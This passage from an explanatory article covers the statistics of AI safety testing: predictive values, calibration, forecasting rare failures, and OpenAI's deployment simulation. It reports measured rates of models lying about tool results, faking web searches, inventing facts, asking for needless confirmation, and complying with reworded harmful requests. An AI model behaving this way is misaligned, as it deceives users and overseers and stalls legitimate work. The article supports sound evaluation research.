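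The base rate depends on what "risky" means and which models the testers consider. Many models might count as risky if the criterion is occasionally cheating at office work, but very few if it is helping someone carry out a serious attack. A regulator who tests only models that have already drawn complaints will probably face a higher base rate than one who tests every new release, and can therefore trust the same flag more.

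### Moving the threshold

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on where testers set the threshold. If a higher score means more risk, testers who raise the threshold flag fewer safe models but miss more risky ones. The next table assumes that the scores of risky and safe models follow normal distributions with the same spread. The average scores of the two groups must then be 1.68 standard deviations apart for sensitivity and specificity both to be 80%. The last two columns give the positive predictive value.

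| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | If 5% are risky | If 30% are risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 26% | 99% | 58% | 92% |
| High | 52% | 95% | 35% | 82% |
| Middle | 80% | 80% | 17% | 63% |
| Low | 95% | 52% | 9% | 46% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every threshold. To draw it for the 100 models, one ranks them from the riskiest score to the safest and lowers the threshold past them one at a time. Each of the 5 risky models moves the curve up by 1/5, and each of the 95 safe models moves it right by 1/95. A perfect test's curve goes straight up and then straight across, while a useless test's curve stays close to the diagonal.

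The AUC is the area under this curve. Each step to the right passes one safe model and adds a strip whose height is the share of risky models that scored higher than that model. The total area of the strips is therefore the share of all pairs of one risky and one safe model in which the risky model scored higher. The example has 5 × 95 = 475 such pairs. The formula that links d and AUC gives an AUC of 0.88, so the risky model scored higher in about 420 of the pairs.

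All four rows of the table have that same AUC, but their positive predictive values range from 9% to 92%. A buyer who knows only the AUC doesn't know which threshold the testers chose or how many models are risky, so they can't tell how much to trust a flag. In *Risk assessment and receiver operating characteristic curves*, Szmukler, Everitt and Leese (2011) warned psychiatrists that even a highly significant AUC has limited value in clinical practice.

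The AUC also ignores calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Singh (2013), in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment*, points out that it measures only discrimination, the other component of predictive validity. If a tester halved every predicted probability, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* gives the example of two tools that both have an AUC of 0.75, although 15% of the high-risk group reoffend under one and 50% under the other. A single yes-or-no test with sensitivity and specificity of 75% would produce the first figure where about 6% of people reoffend, and the second where 25% do.

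The AUC also doesn't reflect how serious an error is. Every wrongly ordered pair counts the same, whether the risky model flatters its users or helps one of them make a weapon. In *Probability and loss*, Large and Nielssen similarly object to psychiatric risk categories because the instruments can't distinguish common, less serious harms from rare catastrophic ones.

### High marks for a test that tells nothing apart

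Some summaries of accuracy can make a useless test look good. In the first example, someone who cleared all 100 models without testing them would classify 95 correctly, while the testers classified only 80 correctly, so the test has lower overall accuracy than no test.

Machine-learning researchers often report F1 instead. It is the harmonic mean of precision, their name for the positive predictive value, and recall, their name for sensitivity. In terms of the two-by-two table,

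F1 = 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + misses)

Safe cases that the test correctly clears don't appear in the formula, so a test can do well on F1 without clearing any.

This causes trouble on *R-Judge* (2024), a benchmark in which a language model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. Each record contains the user's instruction, the agent's actions and the feedback from its environment, according to *StepGuard* (2026), which uses R-Judge to test guard models, systems that watch an agent for dangerous behaviour. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran the current set of 571 records on models from 2024 and 2025. The benchmark labels 52.7% of the records unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, for a recall of 1, and its precision would equal the share of unsafe records,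 π. Therefore

F1 = 2π/(1 + π) = 0.690 for π = 0.527

Of the 21 models that gave usable verdicts, five scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57.

The same program has a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.5, equal to that of a coin toss. In the table below, the sensitivities and the F1 values of all the models except o3-mini are approximate because they were calculated from the specificities and balanced accuracies that Wang and colleagues published.

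| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 55% | 97% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 39% | 79% | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84% | 86% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Very different judges can get the same middling F1 score. Llama 3.1 8B calls nearly every record unsafe, while o3-mini almost never raises a false alarm but misses close to half of the unsafe records, and their F1 scores are equal. F1 does reward a judge that both catches unsafe records and avoids false alarms, such as DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1 nano scores well below a judge that gives the same answer for every record, even though it can tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. Wang and colleagues say that all five low scorers can do this, but the evidence for Claude 3 Haiku is thin, since its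 balanced accuracy is only 0.51.

F1 also changes with the base rate. The 80% test from the start of this section would have an F1 of 0.29 with 5 risky models and 0.71 with 30, while its balanced accuracy would be 0.80 both times. But balanced accuracy gives equal weight to errors on safe and risky cases, which few buyers or regulators would want. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the whole confusion matrix, from which readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

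The cases in R-Judge are transcripts, so o3-mini's specificity of 97% means that it recognises 97% of harmless transcripts as harmless. This figure does not directly measure whether o3-mini would itself behave well as an agent. Transcripts are the right cases to count for a company choosing a guard model, but using R-Judge scores to flag risky models would require a second two-by-two table, in which each case is a model and the columns record how the models behaved in use.

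### The record of risk tools for people

For decades, psychiatrists and courts have used risk scores to flag people, and researchers have tracked what tens of thousands of those people went on to do. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined 73 samples from 13 countries, with 24,847 people (24,827 in the paper's title). Over an average of about four years, 24% of them offended. The review covers nine widely used tools, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. Some tools calculate a score from facts about a person, and others guide a clinician's judgment. Fazel and colleagues counted a person as flagged if the tool rated them at moderate or high risk.

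*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of algorithms that mostly draw on health records. The studies cover 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. A cohort study follows a whole group of patients, while a case-control study compares people who harmed themselves with people who didn't. The first three rows of the table come from the 2012 review, which gives medians for the AUC, base rate and predictive value. The last three rows come from the 2025 review.

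| Outcome | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent offence | 0.72 | 92% | 36% | 32% | 41% |
| Sexual offence | 0.74 | 88% | 34% | 17% | 23% |
| Any offence | 0.66 | 41% | 80% | 28% | 52% |
| Suicide, cohort studies | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort studies | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 2.1% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control studies | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 2.1% | 16% |

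The tools with the highest positive predictive value in the table have the lowest AUC, and five out of six flags from the algorithms with the highest AUC are wrong. Tools for sexual offending rank people slightly better than tools for violence, but their flags are right only about half as often, mainly because sexual reoffending is about half as common. In the two self-harm rows, the positive predictive values are nearly the same even though the AUCs are 0.80 and 0.93. The case-control algorithms find far more of the people who will harm themselves, but they also raise more false alarms, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is about 9 in both rows.

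Tools for predicting violence look useful mostly for clearing people. In a group of 100 with the median base rate, about 32 would go on to commit a violent offence. The tools would flag 73 people, of whom 29 would offend, and clear 27, of whom two or three would offend. Fazel and colleagues therefore suggest using the tools to screen out people at low risk. They reject using the tools as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release, and conclude that the tools can only "roughly classify individuals at the group level". Even as a screen, the tools would fail to clear 44 of the 68 people who would not offend.

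The suicide algorithms make the opposite trade-off. Their thresholds are high, often counting only the top 5% of patients as high risk, and more than half of suicides occur among people rated low risk. Spittal and colleagues judge the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They calculate that with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the algorithms achieved, 0.1% of the people flagged in the general population would die by suicide. Among people treated in hospital for self-harm, 17% of those flagged for suicide would die by suicide, and 66% of those flagged for repeated self-harm would harm themselves again.

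Other reviews report much higher positive predictive values. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* found an average of 41% across 46 studies and an average AUC of 0.81 across the 84 that reported one, and concluded that prediction was good on average. That review includes suicidal thoughts, which have a much higher base rate than suicide. Study design can also inflate the figure, because researchers in a case-control study set the base rate when they choose how many cases to include. In one study of 600 children in emergency departments, included in the review by Spittal and colleagues, 47% were cases and the positive predictive value was 90%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 2.1%, the value would be about 18%.

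Prediction of reoffending hasn't obviously improved since 2012. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies with 597,665 people. In independent studies of more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Results tended to be better in small studies and in those that a tool's developers had co-written. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for the Static-99, a tool for sexual offending. In the larger one, with 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) found pooled AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for violence after discharge from secure hospitals. Only nine of its 50 studies reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive values, and the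 positive predictive values for violence ranged from 30% to 74%.

### From people to models

The arithmetic is the same for AI models, but the accuracy figures don't transfer. An AUC of 0.72 for predicting violence is no reason to expect the same from an AI benchmark. Models might be easier to predict than people, since testers can run them repeatedly. But a developer can change a model after the test, and customers may connect it to tools and data that the testers never tried.

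Several weaknesses of the older research could easily recur with AI models. Companies that build a benchmark may also report how well it works. Researchers might compare a few notorious models with an equal number of well-behaved ones, a case-control design that sets the base rate at 50%. They might also leave out the doubtful cases. When Fazel and colleagues excluded people the violence tools had rated as moderate risk, the odds ratio between flags and violence rose from 6.1 to 16.8, although the tools were the same. A benchmark that separates the worst models from the best could likewise do poorly on the ones in between, where a buyer most needs help.

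Acting on a flag can also change the outcome it predicted. If a hospital gives high-risk patients extra care and fewer of them become violent, the tool's flags will look wrong. Fazel and colleagues checked for this indirectly by comparing studies that followed people forward with studies that looked back through records, and found no difference in accuracy. The effect could be larger for AI, since a developer can retrain a flagged model before anyone uses it.

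The base rate is harder to find for models than for people. Police and hospital records show roughly how many discharged patients commit a violent offence, but nobody has a comparable count of models that did harm in use, and the rate for one generation of models may not hold for the next. Even if a test's sensitivity and specificity were both known to be 80%, the chance that a flagged model was risky would be 4% at a base rate of 1% and 80% at a base rate of 50%.

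There are also too few models to measure sensitivity well. If testers flagged 4 of 5 risky models, the 95% interval for the test's sensitivity would run from 28% to 99%. Narrowing that interval to about 70% to 90% would take about 60 risky models. At a base rate of 5%, testers would have to follow about 1,200 models to find that many, while Gray Swan's tracker covers 78, several of them from the same developer.

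## When can a score be read as a rate of harm?

A buyer treats a safety test score as a forecast if they expect a model that failed half of the test to misbehave in half of its real tasks. Such forecasts can be badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match the rates people later observe, even if the score ranks models perfectly. In the invented example below, four models take two tests, and researchers later find out how often each model misbehaves in use.

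| Model | Failure rate on test A | Failure rate on test B | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| X | 67% | 20% | 33% |
| Y | 89% | 80% | 67% |
| Z | 94% | 94% | 80% |

Both tests rank the models correctly, but neither gives the correct rate for any of them. Test A overstates every rate. Test B understates the rates for the two safer models and overstates them for the two riskier ones.

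### Measuring calibration

Calibration-in-the-large compares the average forecast with the average observed rate, which is 50% here. Test A's average forecast is (50 + 67 + 89 + 94)/4 = 75%, which is 25 points too high. Test B's is (6 + 20 + 80 + 94)/4 = 50%, so it passes this check even though all four of its forecasts are wrong.

The calibration slope detects the problem with test B. It is the change in the logarithm of the observed odds for each one-unit change in the logarithm of the forecast odds. Between models W and Z, the observed odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. Test B's odds rise from about 1:16 to 16:1, a factor of 256, and so

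slope = ln 16 / ln 256 = 0.5

A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. Test A has a slope of exactly 1, because its odds also rise by a factor of 16. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes the two properties as the "height" and "width" of the forecasts. Test A has the wrong height, and test B has the wrong width. Nobody could detect either error without knowing the rates in use. Someone who knew them could correct test A by dividing all its odds by four, and test B by taking the square root of its odds.

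Two other measures score forecasts of single events, and they reflect discrimination as well as calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both tests forecast 94% for model Z, which misbehaves in 80% of its tasks, so the Brier score for Z is

0.8 × (0.94 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.94 − 0)² = 0.18

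A forecast of 80% would have scored 0.16, and lower is better. Log-loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. For model Z it is

−0.8 × ln 0.94 − 0.2 × ln 0.06 = 0.61

compared with 0.50 for a forecast of 80%. The two measures differ most on confident mistakes. A single forecast can't cost more than 1 on the Brier score, but log-loss has no upper limit. If a tester reads a clean test as a 0% failure rate and the model then fails once, the log-loss is infinite.

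Brier scores can look excellent when the event is rare. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which presents a risk score for dementia, reports a Brier score of 0.010 for an outcome that about 1% of people had. A forecast of 1% for everybody would also have scored 0.010. The paper therefore adds a scaled Brier score, which was only 0.035, meaning that its forecasts removed 3.5% of the error left by forecasting 1% for everybody.

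Good calibration can matter more than a slightly better ranking. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease, using results from two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2 (an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

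Calibration often gets worse when a model is used in a new setting. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting blocked heart arteries, built on patients from 18 European and American centres. In Innsbruck, its predictions were too high on average and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. Moving from a benchmark to ordinary use changes the setting much more than moving between hospitals does.

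A stricter standard requires forecasts to match outcomes at each level of risk, so about one in ten cases with a forecast of 10% should turn out badly. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases that turned out badly and 200 that didn't for checking this. Testers could easily collect 200 failures when each case is a response, but they would need 200 risky models to check forecasts about models.

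### A failure rate depends on the prompts

Benchmark makers usually choose prompts that a model might handle badly, while most real requests are harmless. If a model fails on 20% of a benchmark's prompts, and one real request in 100 resembles them, there would be about two such failures per 1,000 real requests.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) object to benchmark makers calling a failure rate the "probability" of unsafe behaviour, and recommend "observed frequency" or a similar term. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on binary pass/fail rates, 81% covered only known risks that the makers had defined in advance, and 68% tested models on isolated prompts instead of conversations. They coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

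They also show how to move from a failure rate towards a rate in use:

expected failures per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of queries of that kind

The refusal rates came from the benchmark AIR 2024, and the shares came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Sexual content made up 5.93% of queries, violence and extremism 0.79%, hate and toxicity 0.14%, and self-harm 0.05%.

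Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of the benchmark's prompts about sexual content and 85% of those about violence and extremism. Despite these similar rates, the expected failures per query are nearly ten times higher for sexual content (0.194 × 0.0593 = 0.0115) than for violence and extremism (0.152 × 0.0079 = 0.0012). The table gives expected failures per 1,000 queries for four models from 2024. The averages and the totals, which cover all four kinds of content, are calculated from the refusal rates that Yu and colleagues publish.

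| Model | Average refusal rate | Sexual content | Violence and extremism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90% | 11.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85% | 18.5 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83% | 11.7 | 1.6 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 29.7 | 4.0 | 34.2 |

The weighting preserves the ranking of models within each kind of content but not for the total, although Yu and colleagues say that it preserves the ranking. Claude 3 Opus refuses slightly more than Llama 3 8B on average, yet its expected failures are almost 50% higher, because it refuses less of the sexual content that dominates real use.

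The calculation assumes that real requests of each kind are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's prompts, but real requests may well be milder. Some developers also allow sexual content that the benchmark counts as a failure. The share of each kind of request depends on the product, too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users were not a random sample of all users, and a homework helper would presumably get far fewer sexual requests than a companion app. A developer with its own traffic can avoid the weighting by running a new model on a sample of past conversations, as OpenAI does in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

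Total harm also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues tested current models on conversations in which American teenagers disclosed mental-health problems. In conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%, and estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. Because ChatGPT's share of use is about 20 times Claude's, the estimated harm per conversation is slightly lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure would be more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot than to a health ministry, which would care about the total.

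### Severity

An expected number of failures treats every failure as equally bad. To estimate harm, Yu and colleagues multiply the failure rate and the frequency of such requests by a third factor, severity:

expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity

If a failure on violence and extremism did ten times as much harm as a failure on sexual content, the two would contribute about equally to the harm from Claude 3 Haiku. If it did a hundred times as much, violence and extremism would account for about nine tenths of their combined harm. The weight given to a failure's severity can therefore matter more than the measured failure rate. Yet only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

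Yu and colleagues work through an example in which severity has a price, the damages that American courts award for copyright infringement. Under a set of known jailbreaks, GPT-4 Turbo complied with 0.6% of the requests for copyrighted material in a benchmark called HarmBench. About 1% of WildChat queries use a jailbreak, and Yu and colleagues let that stand in for the unknown share that also seeks copyrighted text. For every 1,000 takedown notices there are about two lawsuits. A platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries a day handles 3.65 million queries a year, so it should expect

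0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 = 0.44 lawsuits a year

At $31,591 per award, that comes to about $14,000. Yu and colleagues round this to $10,000 and offer it as an illustration, not a prediction.

This estimate is probably too low even on its own assumptions. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, on which awards of $300 and $3 million average to $30,000. An expected loss requires the ordinary average, which large awards raise much more. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the expected liability is about $180,000 a year. A few very large awards account for most of that liability, and they would be hard to predict from a benchmark or a few past cases.

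### No failures in a thousand tests

The most serious failures may be too rare to appear in a test at all. Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each use, and that uses are independent. It will then pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials. The approximation, the rule of three, works for more than about 30 observations. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

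After 1,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that it is. Testers would need about three million tests with no failures to bring the bound down to one in a million.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for events before trusting a report of zero. The same question applies to the person or program that grades a model. If a grader notices only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no recorded failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The bound also assumes that tests are independent and resemble real use. If 125 runs of the same few scenarios provide only as much information as 42 independent runs, the bound is about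 7% instead of 2.4%, and it applies only to scenarios of the same kind.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe response many times and then a harmful one. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran 5,694 prompts five times each on two small models. For one model, 4,923 prompts produced no failure in the five tries, but 790 of those produced at least one in a separate run of 150 tries. For the other model, 214 of 5,610 did.

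Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collected 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely response, but it complied with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 responses. The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B were 1.6% and 64%, so the two models tied on the usual single-response test but were ten points apart after repeated sampling. The 74% isn't a rate of harm either, because it counts a request that succeeds once in 10,000 tries the same as one that succeeds every time.

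### Forecasting from the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict failures too rare for a test to catch. They assign each query a failure probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurable even if every response so far has been safe. Small probabilities add up when many people use a model. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

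The few queries with the highest failure probabilities often account for most of the danger, and larger sets of queries contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest failure probability in a larger set. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest scores in the test set, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line far enough into the tail. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries rarer than any in the test.

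Suppose the worst query in 100 has a failure probability of 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent halves when the number of queries rises tenfold, and on the fitted line it keeps halving. The worst query in 10,000 should therefore fail once in 100 tries (10⁻²), and the worst in 100,000 once in 10 (10⁻¹). A test with 1,000 queries and one response to each would almost certainly have found no failures.

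To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from small random sets of these queries and compared them with results from much larger sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the version of each from before safety training. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of set sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

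The forecasts are sometimes wrong by several orders of magnitude. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged more than three, a factor of over 1,000. Many of these errors matter little, because the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was under 0.02. But a developer who multiplies a tiny probability by a billion queries needs an estimate with the right order of magnitude.

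For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so this probability understates the danger. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled responses and checked whether each contained a key term. The forecasts were still accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they covered a range of only 10,000 queries.

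Angell and colleagues offer a way to measure the probabilities themselves with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activations so that it complies more often, and collect its harmful responses. They then weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered model. A response that is 100 times more likely from the altered model counts as one hundredth of a response. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But it requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

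The forecasts also depend on the test set reaching far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual queries can tilt it. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. They expect the method to extend that far but haven't shown that it does.

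The assumption most likely to fail is that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Wording alone can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models. One question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes got a harmful response from Phi-4 about once in a million tries, but its most effective rewording got one 19% of the time. Including many rewordings in the test set can partly solve this problem. When Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst of the others, the forecasts were close. However, they seem to have split the requests at random, so most of the held-out requests would have had near-copies in the test set.

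Attackers are a harder problem because they adapt. Jones and colleagues modelled people who send queries from a fixed pool regardless of how the model responds. A real attacker who gets a refusal can change the request and try again, and may quickly reach queries that are very rare in the pool or absent from it.

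## Do tests before release predict behaviour after release?

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards. Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to measure, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. Some failures appear only in use. The report cites a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

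This finding summarises many studies and doesn't measure the size of the gap. To measure it for a particular test, someone has to record a forecast before a release and then count what the model does in use. Outsiders can rarely do the counting because users' conversations are private. In the most direct attempt so far, OpenAI compared the results of a new kind of test and an ordinary one with how its models behaved after release.

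### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Marcus Williams, Hannah Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a new test called deployment simulation. The researchers randomly sample conversations that people had with the model currently in use and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The candidate model, which is awaiting release, writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each known kind, a grader, which is another language model with a fixed prompt, marks the replies that show it. The share of marked replies is the forecast. OpenAI freezes the forecast, releases the model, and later runs the same graders on real conversations with that model.

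Unlike a benchmark score, this forecast needs no weighting by how often people make each kind of request.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven concern harmful content or unhealthy exchanges, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. All are rare, and the most common, inventing facts, occurred in 0.32% of GPT-5.4's replies.

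Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts come close to being real predictions, since the researchers worked out the others in retrospect. They registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. They can't have fitted the April forecasts to the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

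The ordinary test is Challenging Prompts, a set of evaluations that OpenAI reports in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. It consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so it is hard, like most safety benchmarks. It covers nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

### Better or worse than the last model?

A developer about to replace one model with another will want to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Nine kinds of misbehaviour and three model replacements give 27 cases in which to check both tests.

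| Actual change in the rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

When the rate changed a lot, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases (95% interval 67% to 99%). Challenging Prompts, the ordinary safety test, did so in 54% (29% to 77%), which is close to chance. When the rate changed little, neither test did much better than chance.

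The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts is less certain than 12 against 7 suggests. The simulation correctly predicted five large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong, and there were no cases of the reverse (exact two-sided p = 0.06). Three of the five concern extremism, where every model scored a perfect zero on Challenging Prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues count as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the simulation got nine out of ten right and Challenging Prompts got seven.

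The 13 cases are also not independent. Most of the large changes were increases with GPT-5.1, decreases with GPT-5.2 and increases again with GPT-5.4. Someone who knew only whether each release was better or worse overall, and predicted that every kind of misbehaviour would change in that direction, would have been right in 10 of the 13 cases. The 95% intervals assume independent cases, so they are too narrow. The effective sample for judging how well the method predicts new models is closer to three releases than to 13 cases.

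Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can only look at how large a change the simulation forecasts. Based on the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them (83%). It also got the direction right in 10 of the other 15 (67%). A large forecast change is therefore worth taking seriously, though with so few cases the difference between 83% and 67% could easily be luck.

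### How often will it misbehave?

Forecasting a rate is harder than forecasting a direction. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Needless confirmation" means that the model asks the user to confirm or clarify something instead of finishing the task. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web.

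| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But for the last three rows, GPT-5.2's rates would have been a more accurate forecast than the simulation's.

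Williams and colleagues had registered that comparison in advance. They expected the simulation to predict better than the assumption that every rate would stay the same, but it didn't. Its predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average log-loss was no lower (one-sided p = 0.66).

This result doesn't show whether the simulation is useful, because a few common kinds of misbehaviour dominate the average and removing just one can change the result substantially. Leaving out invented facts would have put the simulation ahead, and leaving out lies about tools would have put it about two and a half times as far behind.

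The simulation beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a no-change forecast is most accurate when rates change least. Still, a safety test matters most when a new model differs from the old one, and a developer that always assumed no change would miss every deterioration.

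The simulation also came closer than forecasts based on Challenging Prompts for six of the nine kinds that both cover (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a calculation error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The p-value for the April forecasts was 0.006 before the correction. It was 0.13 for the March forecasts, the only ones made before the release.

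The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as expected. The forecast was well below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's, so a developer relying on the forecast would have worried less about a problem that was getting worse. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. This would have given the real rate if the simulation had reproduced real conditions perfectly, but the largest errors remained. They suspect that the software they used to generate the replies differed from what ChatGPT users get, and they have since changed it. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched those conditions perfectly.

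Even a test that perfectly copied real use would have to predict a rate that changes over time. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusts the instructions for ChatGPT models while they are in use, which may explain some of this variation. The variation also means that "GPT-5.2's rate" depends on the weeks measured.

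### A correlation of 0.91

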